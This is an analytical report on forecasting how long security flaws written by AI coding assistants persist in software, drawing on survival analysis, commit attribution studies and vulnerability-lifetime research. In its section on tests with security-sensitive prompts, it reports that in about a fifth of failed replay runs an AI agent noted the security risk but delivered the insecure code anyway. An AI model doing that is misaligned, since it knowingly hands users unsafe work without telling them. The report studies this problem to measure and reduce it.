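# Estimating how long insecure code from AI assistants will persist in software

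## What it means for insecure code to persist

Some of the code that AI coding assistants write is insecure, meaning that it works but has a flaw an attacker could use. Most of the methods for estimating how long such flaws persist come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. An estimate needs a count of the flaws that enter software and a curve for how quickly they leave it. It also has to account for what happens outside the original program, because people copy code, build other programs on it, and run old versions for years. The long records come mostly from code that people wrote, so any forecast for AI-written code relies on an analogy with human code.

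### One flaw, from commit to removal

Data Formulator is a Microsoft Research program that turns tables of data into charts. Its source code is in a GitHub repository, which keeps every past version of every file. Programmers change the repository through commits, which are recorded sets of edits, each with an author, a date and a message. By mid-2026 the repository's front page showed 1,306 commits.

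In January 2026 a maintainer of Data Formulator asked GitHub Copilot to add a feature that lets users replace the data behind a chart and recompute everything that depends on it. Copilot worked as an agent, so it edited the files itself and submitted the result as a pull request (a proposal to merge a batch of commits into the project), instead of suggesting lines for a programmer to accept or reject. One commit in the pull request added a function that received table names from the user's browser and pasted each name directly into a database command, `SELECT * FROM {source_name}`. When the program runs, whatever text the browser sent replaces `{source_name}`.

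SQL injection is an attack in which text entered by a user runs as a command in SQL, the language of databases. In Microsoft's example, a program asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into a query. A user who types `'; drop table Customer --` closes the name early, ends the query with the semicolon, and starts a second command that deletes the customer table. When a program inserts a table name into a query, the usual safeguard is to check the name first against the list of existing tables.

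Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found the Copilot query while running static analysis (automatic checks of source code that do not run it, and that raise some false alarms) over some 300,000 commits labelled as the work of AI tools. Their paper, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, reports that the query stayed in the repository for several weeks, until the maintainer refactored (reorganised) the code. That timing fits version 0.7-alpha, published on 3 March 2026, in which Data Formulator replaced its old in-memory database layer. The query may have been removed sooner, though. During review the maintainer had asked Copilot to leave database tables out for the time being, and Copilot answered that its function now skipped them. If that rewrite already dropped the query, the flaw was on the branch under review for less time than reported. GitHub still listed the pull request as open in June 2026,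 so there is no sign that the query ever reached users.

An insecure pattern is a way of writing code that an attacker can exploit under some conditions. It is a vulnerability if an attacker can actually exploit it in a given program. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they count both together. Another Copilot commit in their data, for example, let a Python program pass text to the system's command line, which is harmless until untrusted input reaches that text. The Data Formulator query is harder to classify. It took its table name from a request, but the surrounding code looked up a database connection by the user's session, so a malicious name might have reached only the attacker's own tables.

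The same pattern was exploitable in eKuiper, an open-source program that processes data streams from connected devices. GitHub's *eKuiper API endpoints handling SQL queries with user-controlled table names* (2025) describes how a remote attacker with no account could run arbitrary database commands by manipulating a table name.

Flaws that someone confirms and reports usually get a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The Copilot query has none. The one entry that cvelogic's *microsoft data_formulator CVE Vulnerabilities* listed for the project in June 2026 concerns a different flaw. An estimate of how long AI-written flaws last would miss this one if it relied on the CVE catalogue alone.

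### Four clocks

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) describe the life of a vulnerability through five events: a programmer introduces the flaw, someone discovers it, the public learns of it, the developers publish a fix, and the last affected machine installs that fix. Nobody knows about the flaw until it is discovered. Between discovery and disclosure, at least one person knows, and the danger depends on that person's intentions. Between disclosure and the fix, everybody may know about the flaw, but nobody can update. After the fix, only machines that have not installed it remain at risk. Any of these periods can be skipped. For instance, if a researcher reports a flaw privately, the developers can announce the flaw and the fix on the same day. The order can also differ, as with the Copilot query, which was removed from the code before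 its description was published.

"How long did it last?" has at least four answers along this line, and published figures often mix them up.

The **source clock** measures the time in the original project from the commit that introduced a flaw to the commit that removed it, which Alexopoulos and colleagues call the code lifetime. One Linux flaw, CVE-2017-18174, entered the kernel in 2015 and disappeared about a year later when a commit tidied up error handling. A new feature brought it back six months after that, and developers fixed it for good within a month. The researchers count the whole period, from the first commit that contributed to the flaw to the last one that fixed it, because many systems run "stable" versions that take in only critical repairs. Nobody had marked the tidying commit as a security repair, so those systems probably stayed exposed throughout.

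The **copy clock** runs separately in each place where someone has copied the code. On GitHub the most common visible copy is a fork, a duplicate of a repository under another owner. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, counted 880 forks of Data Formulator in May 2025, before Copilot wrote the query. A later fork that included the query would keep it until its owner merged the maintainer's changes. People also paste single functions into their own programs without recording where they came from, so no fix or warning reaches those copies.

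The **release clock** measures how long a flaw persists in published versions. A release is a numbered version that a project offers for others to install, and a release that another program needs in order to work is that program's dependency. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), a study of the main store of Java packages, starts the clock at the earliest release that contains the flaw and stops it at the earliest later release that does not. The clock keeps running while a fix is in the repository but not in a release. Chains of dependencies lengthen the time, because each package needs a clean version of the one beneath it before it can be fixed. In *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025), also on Java packages, the mean time to a fix grows from 215 days at the start of the chain to 2,075 days ten levels up, with each level taking about as long as any other.

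The **machine clock** runs on each computer that has the software installed. Typing `pip install data_formulator` installs one release, which stays unchanged until someone updates it. For the flaw that does have a CVE, a code injection that OSV's *CVE-2026-41094* (2026) dates to 12 May 2026, the record lists thirteen affected releases, from 0.1.2 to the second alpha of 0.7, and gives 0.7 as the repaired version. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, gives the starting version as "0", its convention for "from the beginning", so the record doesn't show when the flaw was introduced. If someone is still running 0.5 in December, the source and release clocks have stopped but the machine clock is still running. For eKuiper, GitHub listed a repaired release for the 2.x series but none for the older 1.x series, so 1.x users could not stop their machine clock with an ordinary update.

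Confusing different measures of a flaw's lifetime can change the answer by a factor of thirty. Alexopoulos and colleagues find a median of 1,078 days from introduction to fix. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a median "lifetime" of 34 days, counted from the first public trace of the CVE, either its publication or the first commit anywhere that mentions its number, to the last commit in the project that mentions it. This measures how quickly developers react once a flaw has a CVE number, and leaves out the years before anyone knew about it. Both figures are sound for their own purpose, but a forecast of how long AI-written flaws will stay has to start at the commit that introduced them.

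### Survival, removal rate and half-life

For a large group of flaws, the survival function S(t) is the share still present t years after each entered the code. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The removal rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance per unit of time that a flaw still present is removed.

The simplest assumption is a constant removal rate h. Over a short interval Δt a fraction h·Δt of the remaining flaws goes, so

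S(t + Δt) = S(t) · (1 − h·Δt).

Repeating this over ever shorter intervals gives an exponential curve. The mean lifetime m equals 1/h, and

S(t) = exp(−t/m).

The half-life is the time after which half of the flaws are gone. Setting exp(−t/m) to one half, where m is the mean lifetime, gives t = m · ln 2, or about 0.69m. With a mean lifetime of four years, the removal rate is 0.25 a year, half the flaws are gone after 2.8 years, 37 percent remain at four years, and 8 percent remain at ten. The half-life is shorter than the mean because a minority of old flaws raises the mean. Real data can follow this pattern. The exponential curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted to their CVEs has a half-life of 1,041 days, close to the median they observed.

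A constant removal rate also means that a five-year-old flaw is as likely to be removed in the next year as one introduced yesterday. This strong assumption fails badly if some flaws are removed much faster than others. Suppose that 80 percent of flaws have a mean lifetime of one month, because someone notices or rewrites the code early, and 20 percent have a mean lifetime of ten years. Half the flaws are gone after about a month. An exponential curve with that half-life would predict practically none left after five years, yet about 12 percent would remain. The slow group is the lasting fraction, meaning the share of flaws that escape early removal and then decline slowly or not at all. Early data provide little information about its size.

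### Flaws still present and flaws never seen

Studies of insecure code always end while some flaws remain. Liu and colleagues report that in December 2024 Devin, another AI agent, added a web request with no time limit, a known security weakness, which was still in the latest version of the code when they checked more than a year later. The flaw's lifetime is at least that long, but its full length is unknown. Statisticians call such a lifetime censored. The Linux study *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) treats every CVE without a fix at the end of its study window as censored.

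The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each time flaws are removed, it divides the number removed by the number under observation just before, and subtracts the result from one to get the share that survived. It then multiplies these shares together. Suppose a team follows ten flaws for up to twelve months. Two are removed after one month, two more after three months, and one after nine. Three were introduced six months before the study ends and are still present at the end. The last two are still present after the full twelve months.

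| Month | Under observation just before | Removed | Share surviving this step | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.40 |

Only three flaws remain under observation at month nine, because observation of the three late arrivals ended at month six. An estimated 40 percent of flaws survive a year. Counting the late arrivals as survivors would give 50 percent, and excluding them would give 29 percent. The median lifetime is nine months, using the definition in *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, which defines the median as the point where S(t) first drops to 50 percent.

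The same data can also give a constant removal rate. The ten flaws were observed for a combined 59 months (17 for the five that were removed, 18 for the late arrivals and 24 for the last two). Five removals in 59 months give a rate of 0.085 a month, which implies a mean lifetime of 11.8 months and a half-life of about 8.2 months. The five removed flaws alone lasted an average of 3.4 months.

Truncation also produces that last number. If the team had no list of ten flaws and learned of a flaw only when somebody found and fixed it, its data would hold five entries with a mean of 3.4 months and no sign that five more flaws existed. The analyst knows that a censored flaw exists and knows its minimum age, which the arithmetic above can use. A truncated flaw is missing from the data altogether, so correcting for it requires an outside assumption about how many flaws are hidden. The CVE lifetimes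 of Alexopoulos and colleagues have this problem because they include only flaws that someone found and fixed. Przymus and colleagues restrict their data further by keeping only fixes that came within 365 days of publication. Both choices make lifetimes look shorter than they are.

### Why weeks or years matter

Suppose assistants add a steady 100 flaws a month to some body of software. If a flaw lasts one month on average, about 100 are present at any time. If it lasts ten years, the number present climbs towards 12,000 and passes 7,500 by the end of the first decade. Now suppose a better model stops adding flaws entirely. With an average lifetime of one month, 95 percent of the existing flaws are gone within three months. With an average of ten years, 37 percent are still there ten years later.

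If insecure code lasts only weeks, nearly all the benefit comes from better models and more careful review when code is written. If it lasts a decade, better models help only future code, and somebody has to search the old code, perhaps after the people who wrote it have moved on. The remedy also depends on where a flaw spends most of its life. If it sits undiscovered in the source, tools that find flaws can shorten that time. If it remains on machines that never installed a fix published years ago, more searching won't help, and whoever controls the updates has to get the fix installed.

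## Counting the insecure code that AI assistants add

The 100 flaws a month in the last example were an invented figure. A real forecast needs a measured inflow, meaning the number of new flaws that enter software per unit of time. Nobody can count it directly, but it breaks down into three quantities that researchers can estimate separately:

inflow = AI-written code per month × flaws per unit of that code × share merged.

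The unit can be a commit, a pull request or a thousand lines of code, as long as all three factors use the same one. If assistants write 10,000 commits a month, each commit adds 0.05 flaws on average and maintainers merge 60 percent of them, the inflow is 300 flaws a month. If those 10,000 are only the third of AI commits that the analyst could identify, the real inflow is closer to 900. Some datasets contain only code that has already reached a project's main branch, and multiplying those by the merged share would discount for unmerged code twice. Liu and colleagues scanned every branch of each repository, including work that maintainers never accepted, so their counts still need to be multiplied by the merged share.

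### Telling AI code from human code

Many AI coding tools label the commits they contribute to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author. Devin commits from its own account, and the open-source tool Aider adds its name to the developer's name.

These labels are usually right. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and checked 495 detections by hand. Every sampled match on a tool's own account was correct. Matches on text patterns in commit messages were correct 75 percent of the time in their October 2025 data and 90.5 percent in their April 2026 data. In a few cases, a person had written the commit and only credited the agent.

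The bigger error comes from missing labels. A search for Claude Code's account alone found 28,154 commits in the October 2025 data. Adding the message patterns raised the total to 850,157, thirty times as many, and that is still a minimum. When a programmer uses GitHub Copilot inside an editor, it leaves a label in fewer than 0.5 percent of commits, although 92,276 projects contained a Copilot settings file. The Cursor editor left no labelled commits. A settings file shows that someone set up the tool, but not which lines it wrote. Among 21,078 projects with Claude settings files, 63.6 percent also had a commit labelled as Claude's.

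The mix of AI tools differs between pull requests and commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five AI agents opened. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 labelled commits, because projects often squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Agents that open pull requests mostly add features, while agents that commit directly fix bugs more often than people in the same projects do. A flaw rate measured in pull requests may therefore not hold for direct commits, or the reverse.

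A trained detector needs no label, because it judges the code itself. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built one and ran it on changes to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories between 2022 and mid-2025. On test files, half human and half AI, it was right 71.8 percent of the time. Its precision and recall imply that it caught about 72 percent of AI files and wrongly flagged about 29 percent of human ones. If a is the true share of AI files, the detector therefore flags

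0.72a + 0.29(1 − a).

The detector would flag 29 percent of files even if none contained AI code. Wang and colleagues report an AI share of 45.4 percent for TypeScript, which this formula corrects to about 38 percent. For Java they report 25.4 percent, which is below the 29 percent expected if people had written everything. The detector's error rate on real Java must therefore differ from its rate on the test files, and nobody knows by how much. The human half of the test set dates from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may classify modern human code differently. Their timeline also puts AI's contribution at 60 to 68 percent throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only that November. The detector's totals are too unreliable to serve as the first factor, though differences between kinds of project may still be informative.

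Tracing starts from a known vulnerability and works backwards. The analyst finds the commit that fixed it, uses `git blame` to see which earlier commit last changed the repaired lines, and checks that commit for an AI label. Vibe Security Radar, a tracker run by a Georgia Tech laboratory, also has a language model judge whether the labelled commit caused the flaw. `git blame` can point to the wrong commit, for example when someone has since reformatted the line. It also works badly when the flaw is a missing check, since there is no line to trace. Tracing misses every AI commit without a label and every vulnerability without a public fix.

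*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) describes a search of public GitHub activity for commit messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for a fault, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". The search found 914 candidates. Since agents make hundreds of thousands of labelled commits a month, this method can provide examples of faults but can't be used to estimate their rate.

### Flaws per commit in real projects

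Liu and colleagues provide the most useful field estimate of the second factor. They studied 302,579 AI-attributed commits (commits that a visible trace links to an AI tool) in 6,299 repositories, and ran the scanner Semgrep on the changed files before and after each commit. They counted a security issue as introduced if it appeared only afterwards, on a line that the commit had changed. They found 22,687 such issues in 5,142 commits. This means 1.7 percent of the commits added at least one issue, with an average of 4.4 issues in each of those commits and 0.075 across all commits. The average across all commits ranged from 0.043 for Devin to 0.103 for Claude, but this may be because people use these tools for different work.

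Two of Semgrep's rules account for 59 percent of these issues. One flags file paths assembled from variable parts, and the other flags unsafe text templates. Both mark insecure patterns, not proven vulnerabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 issues by hand for false alarms. They could judge 99, and 85.9 percent of those were real. But the sample covered all kinds of issues, and only 4.7 percent of all issues were security issues, so it probably contained about five of them, and the error rate for security issues alone is unknown.

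AI-attributed commits also fixed security issues, about one for every 1.5 they introduced. The inflow should still use the full 22,687, because the forecast counts fixes as removals, and subtracting them here would count them twice. Wang and colleagues' results on this balance conflict. Their analysis by language shows AI introducing more vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language, but their timeline shows it fixing more than it introduces in most periods.

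Projects differ widely from the average. Liu and colleagues studied only production code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, from repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Wang and colleagues found the heaviest AI use in small and medium-sized projects. The ten repositories with the lowest AI share averaged about 15,400 files, against 2,700 for the ten with the highest. The detector flagged 34 percent of core program files but under 10 percent of configuration and data files. A gap that large is probably real, even with a poor detector, although its error rate may also vary by file type. Because the mix varies, an analyst should estimate inflow separately for each kind of project and then add the results.

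### Applications written almost entirely by AI

In vibe coding, a person describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it, often without anyone reading the code. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 such applications from GitHub, all built with Claude Code or Lovable, a website for making applications by chat. An AI tool had made each application's first commit and at least 90 percent of both its commits and its lines of code. Of the 8,695 web applications among them, 984 were running on the public internet, and the researchers audited a random 200 of these.

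Two AI agents, each working with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. After removing duplicates and flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent tested whether an attack could work, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these and kept 1,186. These are vulnerabilities in the strict sense, so the figures aren't comparable with Semgrep's warnings. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91 percent) had at least one vulnerability. The researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical in severity, and the most common kind gave users access to data or functions that should have been off limits to them.

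The applications averaged 0.41 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, but the rate fell with size, from 0.85 in applications of up to 5,000 lines to 0.22 in those above 20,000. Applying the average to a large program would therefore overstate the number of vulnerabilities in it. The third factor in the product is close to 1 here because no maintainer has to approve the agent's code before it goes live.

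This part of the inflow could be very large. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's report of more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. If 11 percent went live with about six vulnerabilities each, they would add about 65,000 vulnerabilities a day. The real number is probably much lower, because Deng and colleagues studied only documented projects with at least 500 lines and ten commits, and many Lovable applications must be smaller. Most may also have few users and little worth stealing. But a count limited to popular repositories would miss all of them.

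### What reviewers let through

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the third factor. It covers 675 security-related pull requests, selected from 33,596 AI pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars. Maintainers had merged 52.4 percent and closed 32.4 percent without merging, and the rest were still open. Semgrep detected at least one newly added issue in 104 of the 675.

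The breakdown by agent and outcome implies that maintainers merged 51 of those 104 pull requests, or 49 percent, compared with 53 percent of those with no finding. Excluding those still open, they merged 64 percent of the flawed pull requests and 61 percent of those with no finding. Reviewers seem to have done little to filter out flaws, even in pull requests about security, where one would expect closer review.

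The merged share is lower for issues than for pull requests. The 104 flawed pull requests contained 853 issues, and at least 421 of them were in 15 Copilot pull requests that maintainers rejected. An analyst who starts from issues per commit, as Liu and colleagues do, needs the share for issues.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the security issues that AI assistants add to open-source code. Khosravani and Mockus traced more than 320,000 labelled commits a month at the peak in early 2026. At 0.075 issues per commit, that gives 24,000 security issues a month, or 12,000 if projects merge only half of the commits. The rate is probably too high for the average commit, because Liu and colleagues excluded commits that did not change production code. The number of commits is certainly too low, because most editor-based assistants leave no label.

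The gap between visible and total AI code may be the largest source of error in the calculation. In projects with at least one AI-attributed commit, Khosravani and Mockus found that such commits rose from 1.6 percent of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026. By July, the news site The Next Web was reporting that AI writes half of all code. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one covers commits in public projects and the other covers all code, but the difference shows how much the first factor in the calculation could change.

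### Tests on security-sensitive prompts

Controlled tests avoid the attribution problem because the researchers know which model wrote the code. The best-known series comes from Veracode, which sells software security testing and so has a commercial interest in the result. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Veracode had tracked more than 100 models for a year and that 56 percent of their answers passed its security checks. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) put the figure at 55 percent the year before. The best model in the summer round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent of the time, and larger models did no better than small ones. Claude and GPT-6 models led Veracode's October round, but *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described progress as slow.

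In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 Python tasks from LLMSecEval, a public set of prompts that each invite a particular security weakness. Each model did every task 20 times, and two scanners checked the code. The scanners flagged nothing in 54 percent of first drafts from Opus 4.8, 47 percent from Sonnet 4.6, 35 percent from Sonnet 5 and 31 percent from Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, so newer models don't always write safer code.

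Deng and colleagues tested whether newer models would reintroduce real vulnerabilities. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities they had found, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short prompt and GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, the flaw came back in 25.7 percent of runs. The rate was 39.5 percent with the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna and 26.2 percent with the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol. Small changes to the prompt's wording affected the rate more than switching from Terra to Sol. Asking for code "ready for production" cut it to 11.0 percent, while a detailed technical prompt raised it to 45.7 percent, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally. In about a fifth of the failed runs, the agent had noted the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway.

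None of these percentages can be used as the second factor, because the testers chose tasks in which an insecure solution is available and tempting, and most commits contain no such task. The rate per commit is roughly the share of commits that involve a security-sensitive choice, multiplied by the failure rate on such choices. If 40 of 1,000 commits involve one and the model fails 44 percent of the time, Veracode's average, about 18 commits, or 1.8 percent, would carry a flaw. Applying the 44 percent to every commit would give 440. The figure of 40 is made up, but the result is close to the 1.7 percent that Liu and colleagues measured, so a high benchmark failure rate is compatible with a low rate per commit.

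The mix of prompts is also artificial. Surikov used about three for each of nine weaknesses, whereas two patterns dominate in real repositories. The replay test starts from tasks that had already gone wrong once, which raises its failure rate further. Benchmarks also leave out any corrections a developer would make before committing the code. These tests are most useful for comparing models under fixed conditions. If a new model halves the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks, that is some reason to lower the expected rate per commit, though not necessarily by half.

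### Counting back from disclosed vulnerabilities

Vibe Security Radar applies the tracing method to advisories, which are published notices of known vulnerabilities. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, it had scanned more than 43,000 advisories and confirmed 74 cases in which AI-written code introduced the flaw, 14 of them critical. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper on security checks for AI-written code, dates that count to 20 March 2026. On 24 March, the tracker's front page (Georgia Tech SSLab, *Vibe Security Radar*) showed 78 cases among 46,831 advisories.

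Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17 percent, which is almost useless as an estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that AI tools cause, because the tracker could trace a fix for only 24 percent of the advisories. Among those roughly 11,200 advisories, the share is 0.7 percent. Many of the commits behind the remaining advisories may have come from AI tools that left no label. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, says in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count is a lower bound. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. It appears to be largely vibe-coded, but most of the AI labels are gone and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. He estimates from projects like this that the true number is 5 to 10 times higher, or 370 to 740 cases at the March count. These projects use AI unusually heavily, so the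 multiplier is a guess for other software.

Truncation, the omission of flaws that have no advisory yet, probably hides more cases than missing labels do. If the flaws that assistants wrote in 2025 last as long as the human-written ones that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, most of them have no advisory yet. The tracker's monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Part of that rise must come from the growing amount of AI code, but more labelling and more searching for flaws would produce the same rise.

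### Whether AI code is worse than human code

Most of the studies above have no human comparison. Liu and colleagues left one out because unlabelled commits may also contain AI code, which could make the baseline misleading. Deng and colleagues list their results beside industry-wide rates from OWASP, a non-profit body that ranks web security risks. Broken access control affected 64 percent of their applications and 3.74 percent of OWASP's. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly because the methods differ greatly. Nobody has run their audit on similar applications written by people.

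Two of the studies do compare the two groups directly.

| Source | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits later reversed, Claude Code projects | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits later reversed, OpenHands projects | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits later reversed, Aider projects | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Wang and colleagues | Median severity of vulnerabilities, out of 10 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
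| Wang and colleagues | Vulnerabilities open to attack over a network | 86.8% | 80.8% |

Khosravani and Mockus also looked at the commit just before each human bug fix in the same file. For all three agents, AI commits appeared there 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as their share of the project's commits would predict. This may mean that AI code causes fewer bugs, but the result covers bugs in general, and security flaws may behave differently. Developers may also give agents the easier work. Khosravani and Mockus call this result their weakest evidence, because between 15 and 46 percent of later commits were missing from their data, so the commit that seemed to come just before a fix often did not.

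The comparison by Wang and colleagues depends on how accurately their detector separates AI code from human code. They attribute more than 75 percent of vulnerabilities to people, which seems to leave a modest share for AI, but a detector that wrongly flags 29 percent of human files as AI-written could produce that share from purely human code. The similar severity scores are also weak evidence, because misclassified files mix the two groups and make them look alike.

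The only figure that shows AI code to be clearly worse comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review. *VibeGuard* cites the company's finding that AI code has 1.7 times as many issues, but that figure covers issues of every kind, with no separate rate for security.

The evidence doesn't show that a line of AI code is less secure than a line of human code. The inflow can be estimated without this comparison, from the number of flaws that AI code adds. The comparison does matter for estimating how many flaws would not exist without the assistants. If AI code has as many flaws per line as human code but assistants double the amount of code people ship, the number of new flaws also doubles. AI commits may also be larger. In a small sample from OpenHands projects, Khosravani and Mockus found a median of 52 added lines per AI commit and 28 per human commit. With equal flaw rates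 per line, an AI commit of median size would have nearly twice as many flaws as a human one.

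## Measuring how long vulnerabilities have stayed in source code

AI assistants have written code in bulk for only a few years, so nobody has yet tracked the flaws in that code for a decade. The long records of how long flaws stayed in source code come from human-written open-source projects, some with more than twenty years of history. A forecast can take its first removal rate from these records, but the rate needs a large correction because they include only flaws that somebody found.

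### Tracing a fix back to its origin

The commit that fixes a flaw shows when it was fixed, but there is usually no record of when the flaw was introduced, because whoever wrote it didn't know about it. Researchers work backwards from the fix with `git blame`, as Vibe Security Radar does, and often end up with several candidate commits.

Suppose a fix in January 2020 changes four lines, three dating from January 2012 and one from January 2016. The flaw lasted four years if the newest commit introduced it and eight if the oldest did. Alexopoulos and colleagues average the dates, weighting each commit by the number of changed lines that came from it. This gives an introduction date of January 2013 and a lifetime of seven years.

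In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson date each vulnerability to the most recent earlier commit that touched the lines its fix changed, so their lifetime estimates are deliberate lower bounds. In 6.5 percent of cases the estimate was under ten days, and a manual check showed that someone had happened to edit the same lines shortly before the fix. Their method can't trace fixes that only add lines, which made up 22.8 percent of the total. Alexopoulos and colleagues handle these by tracing the lines just before and after the added code.

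They could test both methods because security teams and researchers had already identified the commits that introduced 1,171 vulnerabilities in Linux, the Chromium browser and the Apache web server. The true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days. Choosing the newest commit underestimated this average by 347 days, and the weighted date overestimated it by 117 days. For individual flaws, the error of the weighted date had a standard deviation of 932 days, so a flaw that it dates to 2015 could easily have entered the code in 2013 or 2017. Trying to identify the exact commit doesn't solve this. VCCFinder, an earlier tool that tries to do so, was right about 40 percent of the time in their test, although its designers had put its accuracy at 96 percent.

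Averages are more reliable because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. Alexopoulos and colleagues put the margin of error at 395 days either way for a group of 20 flaws and 176 days for 100, and they report no mean for fewer than 20. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of flaws, so for 1,000 it would be under 60 days. Systematic error doesn't shrink as flaws are added. Estimates averaged 163 days too long for Linux and 38 days too short for Chromium, so a gap of a few months between two projects is weak evidence of a real difference, however many flaws each has.

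Linux developers often add a `Fixes:` line to a repair, naming the commit that introduced the bug. This avoids most of the guesswork about when the bug entered the code. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected every such line since 2005. The developers who wrote these lines usually knew the code, but only about 28 percent of the commits that mention a fix include one.

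### How long the flaws lasted

Alexopoulos and colleagues linked 5,914 CVEs in eleven C and C++ projects to their fixes and obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. Chromium averaged 758 days, Linux 1,733, and OpenSSL 2,602. They fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 1,041 days, which stays within 2.5 percentage points of the data at every tenth of the distribution. The curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98 percent of the flaws. Beyond that it fits less well, as expected, because no flaw can be older than its project.

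The curve implies that a flaw that somebody eventually found had about a 22 percent chance of being fixed in any given year, whatever its age. Severity also seems to make little difference, since Li and Paxson found almost no correlation between a flaw's severity score and its lifetime.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between flaw types within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Across all eleven projects combined, memory flaws lasted 1,634 days on average and input-validation flaws 1,354. This gap is an example of Simpson's paradox: the projects have different mixes of flaws, and projects where flaws last longer have more of certain types.

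*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, by Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, covered far more projects, tracing 3,663 CVEs across 1,096 GitHub repositories in many languages. Measured from the last commit that contributed to a flaw, the median lifetime was 511 days and the mean was 948. Developers changed the affected files a median of nine times before the flaw was gone. Lifetimes would be considerably longer if measured from the first contributing commit, because 61 percent of the flaws built up over more than one commit, and in those cases the first came on average 1,520 days before the last. Two of the researchers checked 376 links between a flaw and a commit and found 68 percent correct. Most of the wrong links came from fixes that also contained unrelated changes.

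The 125,183 kernel bugs in Qu's dataset had a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years. The dataset includes bugs of all kinds, and only 158 records have a CVE number.

| Source | Flaws | Clock starts at | Median, years | Mean, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | CVEs, 11 C/C++ projects | Weighted average date | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Iannone and colleagues | CVEs, 1,096 projects | Last contributing commit | 1.4 | 2.6 |
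| Li and Paxson | CVEs, 682 projects | Newest change to the repaired lines | 1.2 (middle project) | not given |
| Qu | All bugs, Linux | Commit named in the fix | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Measuring from release dates gives longer lifetimes for some software. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) found that vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries lasted a median of 4.18 years.

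The lifetimes in the last row of the table differ from the others in the shape of their distribution as well as in length. If developers removed bugs at a constant rate, a mean lifetime of 2.1 years would give a median of about 1.4 years and leave 0.9 percent of the bugs after ten years. In Qu's data, the median is half as long, and 4.2 percent of the bugs lasted ten years. Kernel bugs look like a mixture of a large group that developers remove within months and a fraction that lasts much longer.

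CVE records probably miss most of the flaws that are removed quickly. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that most kernel bugs found by automated testing never get a CVE, sometimes because developers fix them before the next release. A flaw that disappears in a rewrite, as the Copilot query in Data Formulator did, gets no CVE either. The exponential curve may therefore describe only flaws that escaped early removal. If so, applying its 4.1-year mean to all new flaws would overstate their average lifetime.

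### The flaws that nobody has found yet

The second bias, truncation, is harder to see and has the opposite effect, making lifetimes look shorter than they are. Suppose a project gains 100 flaws a year for ten years, and every flaw has the same constant removal rate, with a mean lifetime of six years. By the end of year ten, developers have found and fixed 513 of the 1,000 flaws, and those 513 lasted an average of 2.5 years. A flaw added at the end of year nine is in the data only if developers found and fixed it within a year, so the recent flaws in the sample all have short lifetimes.

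The same calculation for other true lifetimes gives these results:

| True mean lifetime | Found by year ten | Mean lifetime of those found |
|---|---|---|
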